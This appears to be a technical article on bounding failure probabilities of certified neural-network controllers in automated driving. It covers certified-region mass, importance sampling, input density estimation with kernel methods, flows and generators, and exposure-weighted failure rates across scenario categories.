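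Maurer's other estimate checks each of the last points, say 3,000, against the balls built before it arrived, and counts the points that fell outside all of them. There were fewer balls then than in the final collection, so each point's chance of falling outside was at least *m*. If none did, *m* is below about 0.0029 with 95% confidence. That is nearly three times the limit from a separate sample, but the last 3,000 points can also have balls of their own. Maurer's balls all have the same radius, but the argument also works for certified regions of different sizes, as long as the engineers only add regions and don't retrain the network on the points.

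Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, treat the general case in which the same data shape a rule and test it. They count every point needed to reconstruct the rule and every other point on which the rule fails. If a region depends on 8 of 1,000 points and misses 3 others, the estimate of *m* starts from 11 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 1,000. They prove that the margin on top of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, as it does for a region fixed in advance. The proof assumes that if the procedure has passed over a set of points, adding one more point can't make it choose that set. If every point has a ball and no ball is redundant, the count equals *n* and the estimate is 1, as it should be, because the data contain no independent check.

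The same problem affects regions learned from samples without a proof. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) presents RF-ProVe, which uses randomised decision trees to find boxes where a network satisfies a property. A box can look safe because few sample points landed in it, so RF-ProVe resamples before giving guarantees on how pure the boxes are and how much of the safe set they cover.

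### What certification adds to direct testing

If 3,000 random draws all land in *C*, then *m* is below 0.001. But if engineers run the network on 3,000 random inputs, check every answer and find no failures, the failure probability λ itself is below 0.001 with the same confidence. The certificates therefore add nothing in this example, because direct testing needs no verifier and also covers radar errors, rounding and everything else that contributes to *e*.

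An analyst who picks the wrong inequality can overestimate how many samples direct testing needs. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky et al., 2024) presents a toolbox that tests whether a network's output stays within a given set. For a probability of 0.999 and 99.9% confidence, one of its methods needs 12,510 samples and the other 3,800,452. The second method bounds the error of a whole distribution function, which is much more than the test requires. If the set is fixed in advance, the binomial bound needs only 6,905 samples, provided none of them fails.

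Certificates help when labels are scarce, because a program can check whether an input lies in *C* without the correct answer. Unlabeled recordings are therefore enough to bound *m*. Testing directly for failures requires an oracle, a mechanism that detects every failure. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, point out that an oracle is fairly easy to provide for a nuclear protection system, because every simulated emergency should shut the reactor down. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands at the Sizewell B power station in England to support a failure probability of 10⁻³. For camera images, people usually have to supply the correct answers.

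Certificates also remain valid when the input distribution changes, because a proof about a box of gaps and speeds doesn't depend on how often cut-ins land in that box. If an operator moves a shuttle from Seville to Bergen, the old tests are no longer a random sample of its inputs, but the old *C* is still valid. Three thousand unlabelled recordings from Bergen can give a new limit on *m*. The old limit on *e* still applies only if it holds at every certified input, as the radar limit for the braking controller does.

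### Testing only outside the certified region

The third gain, usually the largest, is that engineers can use their labelled tests where there is no proof, as in the earlier cut-in example. Czech, Jakobs and Wehrheim do something similar for software in *Just test what you cannot verify!* (2015). They use the partial results of a verification run to construct a smaller "residual program", which they then give to ordinary testing tools. This significantly reduced the testing effort in their experiments.

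Suppose that *e* = 0 and that *m* is at most 0.03. The engineers draw 10,000 independent inputs from the part of the input distribution outside *C*, and the network passes every test. The outside error *r* is then at most about 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, so

λ ≤ *rm* ≤ 0.0003 × 0.03 = 9 × 10⁻⁶.

Direct testing would need about 330,000 failure-free tests to support the same limit. The certificates reduce the number of tests by a factor of 1/*m*, or 33.

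Testing only inputs outside *C* doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of driving. If the inputs come from recorded traffic, engineers still need about 330,000 cut-ins to find 10,000 outside *C*, though they don't have to label or replay the other 320,000. A simulator or test track that produces uncertified cut-ins directly could replace the driving too, but only if it reproduces their relative frequencies.

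The saving also depends entirely on *e* being zero, as a formula from Bishop and Povyakalo shows. They consider demands of several classes, where class *i* has probability *pᵢ* in operation and has passed *nᵢ* tests without a failure. With confidence 1 − α,

λ ≤ max(*pᵢ*/*nᵢ*) × ln(1/α).

The class with the fewest tests relative to its frequency determines the bound. If *C* has a proof, it drops out of the calculation, and the remaining class gives (0.03/10,000) × 3 = 9 × 10⁻⁶. If the analyst doesn't trust the proof, *C* becomes an ordinary class with probability 0.97, and keeping the same bound takes another 323,000 failure-free tests in *C*, for the same total as direct testing. If *e* is 10⁻⁴, as for the earlier braking controller, the bound stays near 10⁻⁴ however many tests the engineers run outside *C*.

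### Joint confidence

The limit of 9 × 10⁻⁶ holds with 95% confidence if *m* ≤ 0.03 is certain. If the limit on *m* also comes from a sample and has 95% confidence, both limits are guaranteed to hold together with only about 90% confidence.

The two limits can again share the permitted 5%, but not necessarily equally. Because unlabelled draws are easy to obtain, most of the 5% should go to the limit on *r*. For example, if 250 of 10,000 unlabelled cut-ins fall outside *C*, *m* is below 0.03 with more than 99% confidence. The 10,000 tests then need only 96% confidence, which gives *r* ≤ 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. The product *mr* is therefore at most 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ with at least 95% confidence, so the uncertainty about *m* raises the bound only slightly.

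How the analyst combines the limits matters far more when there are many cells. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) estimates how often a perception system detects an object in each of many bins, and divides the total error probability equally among the bins' intervals. This is safe, but if the analyst only wants an upper limit on an average, the result can be much looser than necessary.

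Suppose the uncertified 3% consists of 100 equally likely cells, and each cell passes 100 tests. Bounding each cell separately at 99.95% confidence gives an upper limit of about 0.073 on its error rate, so the total bound is 0.0022. The formula from Bishop and Povyakalo gives 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the same 10,000 tests. The separate limits give a larger bound because they allow every cell to have a high error rate at once, although 10,000 successes in a row would then be practically impossible.

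### Verified mass in generalisation bounds

Walker and Lomuscio use verification to tighten generalisation bounds, which limit the gap between a network's error rate on a sample and its true error rate. For a network fixed before the sample, a classical bound holds with confidence 1 − δ:

λ ≤ λ̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

Here λ̂ is the share of failures in *n* random labelled tests. With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin on the right is 0.039.

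Their theorem assumes that the network makes no errors in a verified region with probability 1 − *m*. It replaces the margin with

√(½ ln[(*m* + √(*m*² + 4*a*(1 − *m*))) / 2*a*]), where *a* = δ^(1/*n*).

If the region has 90% of the mass, the margin falls from 0.039 to 0.028. Verifying the remaining 10%, so that *m* = 0, lowers it only to 0.027, although a network without errors needs no margin. Walker and Lomuscio acknowledge this and attribute it to the inequality they use to get an explicit formula.

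More seriously, the proof sums the difference between λ and the observed loss over all the tests, but leaves out the terms for tests in the verified region as if they were zero. The loss is zero for those tests, so each of these terms is λ.

This makes the theorem false in some cases. Suppose a verifier covers half the probability and the network fails on every other input, so that λ is 0.5. For 1,000 tests and δ = 10⁻⁶, the theorem gives a margin of 0.068. The number of failures behaves like the number of heads in 1,000 coin tosses, so the chance that λ exceeds the observed share of failures by more than 0.068 is about 10⁻⁵, ten times δ. The margin of 0.028 in the earlier example does hold, but for a different reason. With 90% of the mass verified, λ can't exceed 0.1, and the observed share varies so little that the chance of λ exceeding it by more than 0.028 is below 0.1%.

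Some of the paper's numbers also make verification look better than it is. One table implies that verifying 21% of the mass halves the bound for 100 tests with a 5% error rate, but the underlying formula compares λ with the failure rate among tests outside the region, which is normally higher than the rate over all tests. Another table gives 4,300% as the increase in tests needed to halve the classical margin, but the margin shrinks as 1/√*n*, so the correct figure is 300%.

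The binomial bound is better than either margin, even without certificates. These are the 95% limits on λ for 1,000 random tests:

| Failures | Classical bound | Walker and Lomuscio, 90% verified | Binomial bound, no certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 | 0.028 | 0.0030 |
| 50 | 0.089 | 0.078 | 0.063 |

Knowing the certified mass doesn't lower the binomial limit when random tests find no failures. About 100 of the 1,000 tests fall in the uncertified tenth, so *r* is at most about 0.03 and λ is at most about 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, the same limit as before. If the engineers run all 1,000 tests outside *C*, the limit falls to 0.0003.

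### Importance sampling for very small masses

Thirty million draws are too many for most simulators. Importance sampling instead draws inputs from a distribution *q* that puts much more probability outside *C*, and gives each draw that lands outside *C* the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). For example, an input outside *C* that is 1,000 times as likely under *q* as in operation gets a weight of 0.001. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of draws is an unbiased estimate of *m*.

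An analyst still needs a confidence bound for this average, and the binomial formula no longer applies. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one for failure probabilities. They mix the original distribution into *q*, so that a share 1 − α of the draws still comes from *p*. No weight can then exceed *W* = 1/(1 − α). Applied to *m*, their bound with confidence 1 − β is

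*m* ≤ *Z* + √(2*V* ln(2/β) / *n*) + 7*W* ln(2/β) / 3(*n* − 1),

where *Z* is the average of the weighted misses and *V* is their sample variance.

The method was tested on a simulated car that must brake behind another. The set of supposedly safe starting states was based on braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car could brake at only 3 m/s². As the number of simulations *n* grew, the gap between the new bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly as 1/*n*, compared with about 1/√*n* for the binomial bound.

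That advantage exists only if there are failures to find. With no misses, the last term alone is about 8.6*W*/*n* at 95% confidence, while the binomial limit is 3/*n*. Because *W* is above 1, a limit of 10⁻⁷ would take more than 86 million draws, compared with about 30 million for ordinary sampling without a miss.

An analyst estimating *m* can do better because *C*, unlike the set of failures, is known. Only weights outside *C* matter, so *W* can be the largest weight there. Suppose the true *m* is 5 × 10⁻⁸ and *q* makes every input outside *C* at least 1,000 times as likely as in operation. Then *W* is 0.001, and half a million draws would typically be enough for a limit of 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling would need about 120 million, because some of its draws would now land outside *C*.

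With a badly chosen *q*, the estimate can miss most of *m*. Suppose one input has a standard normal distribution and *C* runs from −3 to 4. The true *m* is 0.00138, nearly all of it below −3. If an analyst centres *q* at 4, a draw below −3 has a probability of about 10⁻¹², so the estimate will be about 0.00003, or 44 times too low. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that in cases like this the sample variance can look reasonable while the estimate is far too low. Dietrich and colleagues' mixture would reveal the error here because some draws come from the original distribution. If a region is too rare for those draws to reach, the large last term in their bound accounts for the risk.

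Arief and colleagues propose a different safeguard. They look for the most probable point in each part of the rare region and centre one component of *q* on each of these "dominant points". They also replace the set of failures with a larger set that is sure to contain it, and estimate that set's probability. They train a neural network to learn this larger set from simulations, assuming that any input more extreme than a failing one also fails.

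The resulting "relaxed efficiency certificate" means the estimate has only a small, chosen probability of falling more than a chosen fraction below the true value. The number of simulations the certificate requires grows only as a power of the logarithm of 1/λ. Unlike the formula from Dietrich and colleagues, the certificate doesn't give a numerical bound for a particular sample.

In a two-dimensional example with probabilities such as 4 × 10⁻²⁴, a standard adaptive method found only one of two dominant points and underestimated the probability by half, while reporting a relative error below 1% in some settings. The new method's upper and lower limits contained the true value every time. In a simulated car-following test, Arief and colleagues estimate that checking a crash rate of 10⁻⁸ would take about 400 seconds with their method and 3.7 months with ordinary simulation. *Certifiable Deep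 Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) presents the theory again with numerical examples.

A verifier could supply the larger set without the assumption about extreme inputs. If *e* is zero, every failure lies outside *C*, so the uncertified region contains them all. The region's shape is a problem, because thousands of certified boxes leave a ragged boundary with many dominant points. In the car-following test, a simpler version of the method built its safe set from boxes. It had 5,644 dominant points, while the neural network had 42, and its relative error was about three times as large.

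Importance sampling also loses the main advantage of counting, which is not needing a density. To weight a miss, the analyst must know *p*(*x*) for that input, and a collection of recordings doesn't provide it.

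## Where the input density comes from

Importance sampling and integration over certified cells both require the density *p*(*x*), which nobody can measure directly. Estimating it involves collecting examples of operating conditions, describing each as a list of numbers and fitting a function to the lists. Each step can change the uncertified mass *m*.

### Recordings, fleets, simulators and experts

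The most direct source of an input density is recorded traffic. For the HighD dataset, drones filmed more than 100,000 cars and trucks at six places on German motorways. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) treat each vehicle in turn as the automated car, which gives 109,986 short recordings. The data represent other motorways only if traffic there is similar, and they contain no collisions or near-collisions.

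Customers' cars collect far more data. *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025) analyses 13.6 million and 4.1 million instances of two braking scenarios from Mercedes-Benz cars. A car sends a report only when its assistance systems detect a critical situation, so the fitted density describes those situations and not traffic in general. To convert its probabilities to rates in general traffic, the analyst must know how often reports occur. Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 triggers a report and 20% of the reported cut-ins lie outside the certified region *C*. These contribute 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 to *m*, but this figure omits every cut-in outside *C* that the assistance systems did not detect as critical.

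A manufacturer can also run a field operational test, in which a test fleet drives on public roads according to a chosen plan. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) identifies modelling the distributions for specific test profiles as a major gap, because the number of possible parameters is huge. Refitting the distributions for each system would also require field-test data, so the model would save less driving than intended.

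A simulator can produce unlimited traffic, but that traffic depends on assumptions about how people drive. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, fitted models of acceleration to recordings and ran them in a traffic simulator. When the random part of the acceleration was Gaussian, 35.3 million simulated miles of human driving produced no crashes. At the real rate of about two crashes per million miles, there would have been about 71. A model with heavier tails gave 3.1 crashes per million miles. The reported test statistic implies that this rate comes from only about four simulated crashes, so the model's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 8 per million miles.

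Experts can correct the proportions in existing data, as *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* suggests. If an operator knows that a tenth of a shuttle's trips are after dark, the analyst can give the night images in a collection a total weight of 10%. But no expert knows from experience whether one cut-in in 10,000 or one in 100,000 combines a gap below 8 m with a closing speed above 12 m/s.

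The training set is usually the easiest data to obtain, but it is often a poor choice for estimating the input density. The same paper points out that engineers normally balance training data so that the network learns every category well. Suppose a training set contains ten kinds of traffic sign in equal numbers, and the certified regions cover 99% of the images of nine kinds but only 60% of the tenth. On the training set, *m* is 0.049. On the road, *m* is 0.010 if the tenth kind makes up 0.1% of signs, and 0.166 if it makes up 40%. Reweighting the ten kinds corrects this error, but it can't correct an excess of clear, well-lit photographs within each kind. Raw recordings from service are a better source, and they can be used without labels because fitting a density doesn't require them.

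### From recordings to parameter vectors

To find scenarios in a recording, de Gelder and Op den Camp tag each vehicle's actions, such as "changing lane" or "driving slower", and their start and end times. A program then searches for the combination of tags that defines a scenario category. In HighD, this search found 2,992 cut-ins, 3,069 cut-outs (where the car ahead leaves the lane) and 20,351 cases of a leading vehicle slowing down.

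Each scenario still consists of speeds and positions at many moments. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, reduces a cut-in to the starting distance, the two cars' forward speeds and the sideways speed of the car cutting in. In this model, that car's forward speed stays constant, and its sideways speed stays constant until the lane change is complete. But real drivers often brake or accelerate as they change lanes.

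De Gelder and Op den Camp measured the effect of such simplifications by simulating four driver models in the recorded scenarios and in simplified versions, then comparing the failures. Because the recordings contain no near-collisions, they repeated each scenario with ten starting distances, from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds behind the other vehicle. Their score, F1, combines the share of original failures that the simplified version reproduces with the share of the simplified version's failures that also occur in the original.

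For cut-ins, adding a constant acceleration improved the score. Treating the lane change as instantaneous usually lowered it, because the automated car had less time to react and failed in cases it had originally handled. For a slowing leading vehicle, the regulation's parameters mostly scored poorly because the simplified versions missed many failures.

Missed failures are the dangerous errors in a certificate. A verifier that works on simplified scenarios can correctly prove a box safe even though the car would crash in some of the real scenarios the box represents. Those crashes belong in the inside error *e*, and a more accurate density will not remove them.

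More parameters would reproduce the recordings better but make the density harder to estimate. One compromise is singular value decomposition, which finds a few typical curves whose weighted sums approximate all the recorded ones. *Constrained Sampling from a Kernel Density Estimator to Generate Scenarios* (De Gelder, Cator and colleagues, 2021) used it to reduce 51 speed values covering five seconds to four weights. In the 2024 comparison, four or five numbers from a similar reduction generally scored best for cut-ins. But the weights have no physical meaning. A limit on the starting speed becomes a condition on a combination of all four, so a certified box of speeds becomes a slanted region that is harder to integrate over.

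### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation, which Dong and colleagues used for their cells, averages smooth bumps centred on the data. With *N* recordings *x*₁, …, *x*_*N*, each described by *d* parameters, the estimate is

*p*(*x*) = (1 / *Nh*ᵈ) Σ *K*((*x* − *xᵢ*) / *h*),

where *K* is the shape of the bump, usually Gaussian, and *h* is its width, called the bandwidth. If *h* is too small, the density has a spike at every recording and almost nothing in between. If *h* is too large, probability spreads into conditions that hardly ever occur. A common way to choose *h* is leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts the density at each recording from all the others and picks the bandwidth with the best predictions.

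Smoothing makes the tails too heavy when the true tails fall off quickly. If one parameter has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the kernel estimate is on average a normal distribution with variance 1 + *h*². A standard rule sets *h* to *N* to the power −1/(*d* + 4), so the bandwidth grows as parameters are added. For 2,916 recordings, the rule has this effect on the tails of a single parameter:

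| Parameters in the model | Bandwidth | Estimated probability beyond 3.5 standard deviations | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.0023 | 0.0005 |

A narrower bandwidth would reduce this error but make the estimate depend more on which scenarios happened to be recorded. Even with the best bandwidth, accuracy falls quickly as the number of parameters grows. Ignoring constant factors, matching the accuracy of 100 recordings with one parameter takes about 1,600 recordings with four parameters and 400,000 with ten.

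Models that assume more about the shape of the density need less data. A Gaussian mixture adds up a few broad bumps instead of one for each recording. A copula model estimates each parameter's distribution separately, then models how the parameters depend on each other. Reichenbächer and colleagues compared both with a combination of the two. On the 4.1 million deceleration scenarios, the simplest copula gave a typical scenario about one-fourteenth the density that the mixture did. The combined model did slightly better than the mixture on one dataset and slightly worse on the other. These scores are averages over all scenarios, so they reveal little about the tails.

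### Normalising flows

A normalising flow starts with random numbers *z* from a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and passes them through an invertible function *f* to produce scenarios *x* = *f*(*z*). The density of *x* is

*p*(*x*) = *p_z*(*f*⁻¹(*x*)) · |det ∂*f*⁻¹(*x*)/∂*x*|.

The first factor is the density of the starting value that leads to *x*. The second corrects for stretching, because density falls where *f* spreads the same probability over a larger volume. For example, if *f*(*z*) = 2*z* + 3, the density at *x* = 5 is half the Gaussian density at *z* = 1. In practice, *f* is a chain of neural networks, trained to make the recorded scenarios as probable as possible.

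Flows can follow complicated shapes in many dimensions, but they are known to model tails poorly. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (2019) proves that if a function stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, its output can't have heavier tails than the starting distribution. If the factor is 10, an output 60 units from the centre requires a Gaussian value at least six standard deviations out, which has a probability of about two in a billion. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) overcomes this by adding a transformation with adjustable tail weight. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) addresses the same problem in flow matching, a newer method that learns to turn noise gradually into data.

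### Two estimates from the same cut-ins

In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) tested how much the choice of method matters. They extracted 2,916 cut-ins from HighD and described each by the four numbers in the UN regulation. They fitted a flow and a kernel estimate to between 10% and 100% of the data, and repeated the experiment 50 times for each amount.

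The first test compared the density each method assigned to held-out cut-ins. With 10% of the data, or 292 cut-ins, the kernel estimate was slightly better. With more data the flow was usually better, and above 30% its advantage was clear.

The second test used only extreme cut-ins, which the study defines as those where no other cut-in is higher in all four values or no other is lower in all four. The kernel estimate was significantly better with 40% of the data or less, and the two methods were about equal with more. A dangerous cut-in combines a high speed of the automated car, a low speed of the other car and a short distance. That combination can be rare without any single value being extreme, so this test only partly covers the dangerous conditions.

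De Gelder and colleagues then estimated the probability of a collision for a driver model that brakes gently at first and harder as the danger grows. For each density, they ran 10,000 ordinary simulations, used the most critical ones to build an importance-sampling distribution, and ran another 10,000. The estimated collision probability was about 40 times as high with the kernel estimate as with the flow.

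No ground truth exists to show whether the flow or the kernel estimate is more accurate. The flow may give the tails too little probability, as the theorem about stretching suggests, although that theorem concerns unbounded values and motorway speeds and distances are bounded. It is also possible that the kernel estimate gives the tails too much probability. The fall in its collision probability as data were added and the bandwidth shrank supports this explanation, but the flow's collision probability fell too. De Gelder and colleagues lean towards thinking the kernel estimate is too high, but their tests on unseen data don't establish this, because they found no advantage for the flow among extreme cut-ins.

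Repeating the estimates can't settle the question either. The 50 kernel results from all the data were almost identical only because the method produces the same density every time from the same recordings. A more informative test would draw artificial cut-ins from a known density and check which method comes closer to the true collision probability.

### Scarce data at the edge of the certified region

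The conditions that are hardest to certify tend to be rare in recordings too. Short gaps and high closing speeds leave a controller little room for error, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states often falls in this range, and a verifier can't certify a box that crosses it. Human drivers avoid these conditions because they are dangerous, so recordings contain few of them. If the true *m* is 0.001, a collection of 2,916 cut-ins will contain about three outside *C*.

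Counting three misses gives a 95% upper limit of 0.0027 on *m*. A fitted density may give a much smaller number from the same recordings, mostly because of the assumed shape of the tail. If the factor of 40 between the two methods also applied to *m*, one analyst would report 0.03 and another 0.00075.

Extreme value theory provides a more principled way to extrapolate. It shows that, for many distributions, the excess over a high threshold *u* approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

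P(*X* > *u* + *y* | *X* > *u*) = (1 + ξ*y*/*s*)^(−1/ξ),

where *s* is a scale and ξ determines how heavy the tail is. Traffic researchers apply the theory to measures of danger, such as the time left before a collision. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) uses a related version, which fits a distribution to the most severe near miss in each block of time, to estimate the risk of a crash.

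Suppose that 1% of cut-ins require braking harder than 3 m/s², that *s* is 0.5 m/s², and that the certificates run out at 6 m/s². The probability of exceeding 6 m/s² is then

- 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ if ξ is close to 0,
- 9 × 10⁻⁵ if ξ is 0.1, and
- 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ if ξ is 0.2.

Only about 29 of 2,916 cut-ins would exceed the threshold of 3 m/s². An estimate of ξ from 29 values has a standard error of about 0.2, which is too large to distinguish these three cases. The method also gives the tail of one measure of danger rather than a density over gaps and speeds, so it yields *m* only if *C* contains every scenario below some level of that measure.

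Chen and colleagues used the same formula for the heavier-tailed model in their simulator and fitted it to the whole range of deviations from the predicted acceleration. They report that a Gaussian understates the probability of a deviation beyond five standard deviations by a factor of 71,000 on average. This implies that about 4% of deviations are that large, the most that any distribution with the stated standard deviation allows. Some of the predicted standard deviations are therefore probably too small, which exaggerates the factor.

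For sideways movement at one HighD site, the fitted model has a standard deviation close to 1 but puts about 0.5% of deviations beyond ±5, nearly 9,000 times the Gaussian probability. An analyst who fits a Gaussian to ordinary driving and integrates it over the uncertified region could underestimate that region's probability by a similar factor.

### Densities for camera images

Even an image of 8 × 16 pixels has 128 numbers, far too many for a kernel estimate, so the usual solution is to compress the images first. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) does this with the encoder of a variational autoencoder, as Dong and colleagues did, and fits a kernel estimate to the compressed training images.

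The result is a density over the compressed codes (the latent space), not over images. An encoder can give the same code to a clean road sign and one with a small sticker, while a certified ball in pixel space may contain only one of them. The density of the code then doesn't determine the probability of the ball. The density also reflects the balance of the training set.

Another approach uses a generator, a network that turns a few numbers into an image. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied it to a controller that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on the wing. They trained the generator as part of a generative adversarial network, where it learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from the training images. The generator takes two state variables, the distance from the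 centre line and the heading error, and two latent variables, which represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible.

Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128, which a verifier can handle. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells, found the range of possible steering commands in each, and followed the aircraft's motion from cell to cell. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions with a reasonably small heading error. They also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. These proofs cover every value of the latent variables in a stated range, so they don't require a density.

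### What the generator leaves out

The guarantee applies only to images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on flight simulator images of 200 metres of one runway, so the guarantee doesn't cover real camera images. It doesn't cover rain or dusk either, because other weather and times of day were left for later work.

A generator can also miss part of its own training data. Katz and colleagues trained two simplified versions, and one produced only views between the dashes of the centre line, a fault called mode collapse. The verifier could still have completed a proof with that version. They detected the fault by finding the closest image the generator could produce to each training image, and used the better version. Their measure of coverage, called recall, is the share of training images within a chosen distance of a generated one.

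Recall is close to what the failure bound needs, but two steps are missing. The generator's four inputs can produce only a four-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of images, and a camera image will almost never lie exactly on it. Strictly, the certificate therefore covers images with a total probability of zero, and *m* is 1. The first step is to prove that the controller also works for every image within some distance of the surface. For future work, Katz and colleagues propose combining the generator with small disturbances of this kind. The second step is to measure recall at that distance on new images from operation, because a generator will usually match its training images better than new ones. For a whole taxi run, every frame has to be within that distance.

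The distribution of the generator's inputs doesn't show how often each state or image occurs in use. The training states were spread uniformly over 22 metres of sideways position and 60 degrees of heading, whereas an aircraft in use spends most of its time near the centre line. The latent variables were uniform between −1 and 1, but images near the ends of this range had visible faults, so the proof covers only −0.8 to 0.8. This restriction removes 36% of the probability in the latent space but hardly changed recall, so probability in the latent space is a poor guide to how often images occur.

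### Latent variables with physical meaning

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the abstract latent variables with physical quantities such as lighting. Its generator learns from simulated images with known values for the state and these quantities. For colour images of a road with an obstacle, the generator scored 0.823 for structural similarity to unseen images, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier generator with 130 times as many parameters scored 0.489.

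They used the new generator to verify an emergency braking system over 10,000 cells of starting distance and speed. After 550 hours on a graphics processor, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. The other 1,825 were unresolved, nearly all because the program had not reached them yet. These results are for a simpler perception network that estimates distances less accurately than the original, which would have taken too much computation to verify fully.

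The share of safe cells, 47%, is again a share of volume. But physical latent variables make a probability easier to calculate, because an analyst can use weather records and the operator's timetable to estimate how often each lighting condition occurs, and traffic data to estimate how often each starting state occurs. The analyst still has to model how lighting and starting state depend on each other, since drivers may keep different distances in poor light.

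The remaining gap is between the generator and the camera, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the two. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) makes this gap easier to close by requiring only that the controller respond to generated images almost as it would to camera images. The images don't have to match pixel by pixel.

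Engineers can test this condition without a density over images. They could take independent recordings from operation, give the controller both the real image and the generated one for the same state, and count how often its commands differ by more than the proof allows. They could then add an upper limit on that frequency, calculated for whole braking manoeuvres, to the failure bound.

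## How often scenarios occur, including those never recorded

Automated driving engineers describe traffic at two levels. Exposure is how often a category of scenario occurs, such as a cut-in, usually per hour of driving. Within each category, a density describes how parameters such as gap and closing speed vary, but it doesn't show whether a car meets five cut-ins an hour or one a week. An analyst can multiply the failure probability per cut-in by the exposure to get a failure rate per hour, then compare it with the rate for human drivers.

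### The sum over categories

Let ν*ᵢ* be the exposure of category *i*, and let λ*ᵢ* be the probability that one occurrence ends in a failure. Over *T* hours, a car meets the category ν*ᵢT* times on average and fails in a share λ*ᵢ* of those cases. Adding up the categories and dividing by *T* gives the failure rate per hour:

Λ = Σ ν*ᵢ*λ*ᵢ*.

Averages add up even when events depend on each other, so the formula still holds if cut-ins come in bursts. Each category has its own certified region, and therefore its own *mᵢ*, *eᵢ* and *rᵢ*. Applying the law of total probability within each category gives

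Λ = Σ ν*ᵢ*[*eᵢ*(1 − *mᵢ*) + *rᵢmᵢ*].

In *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) estimated the exposure of three scenario categories from 63 hours of driving. The table combines these estimates with hypothetical certificates and tests. The cut-in row uses the braking controller with *m* = 0.03. The last category has no certificate, but about 3,000 failure-free tests support *r* = 0.001.

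| Category | Exposure per hour | *m* | *e* | *r* | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading vehicle slows down | 20.6 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 0.0023 |
| Cut-in | 4.71 | 0.03 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 0.0019 |
| Approaching a slower vehicle | 4.62 | 1 | – | 0.001 | 0.0046 |

The total is about 0.0088 per hour, or one failure every 114 hours. Even a perfect proof for cut-ins would lower this total by only about a fifth.

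The product ν*ᵢmᵢ* is the rate at which a car meets uncertified scenarios of one category. For cut-ins it is 4.71 × 0.03 = 0.14 per hour, or about one every seven hours. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, work backward from such a rate. They choose a very low one, then look for a range of parameters such that scenarios outside it occur only at that rate. Scenarios inside the range count as reasonably foreseeable, a term from the UN regulation on automated lane keeping.

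### Rates and shares of time

De Gelder and Op den Camp measure exposure by counting the scenarios their tag search finds in each category and dividing by the hours of recording. They found 297 cut-ins in 63 hours, which gives the 4.71 per hour in the table.

Counting occurrences works for short events but is less suitable for lasting situations, such as following a lorry for 20 minutes, because the car could fail at any moment during them. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams, with a different formula for each type. For short events, the formula multiplies the rate of the scenario by the probability of hazardous behaviour each time it occurs. For lasting situations, it multiplies the share of driving time spent in the situation by the hourly rate of hazardous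 behaviour during it. Both products are rates per hour, so they can be added. Multiplying by the probabilities of a collision and of an injury then gives an injury rate.

In the second formula, the uncertified mass *m* becomes the share of time spent outside the certified region *C*, and *e* and *r* become rates, which can exceed 1. Without evidence about behaviour outside *C*, the analyst can count every departure from *C* as one failure. Suppose a car follows lorries for 20% of its driving time and spends 1% of that time outside *C*, which is 7.2 seconds per hour of driving. If a typical departure lasts 3.6 seconds, the bound is two failures per hour. If it lasts 36 seconds, the bound is 0.2 per hour, although *m* is the same.

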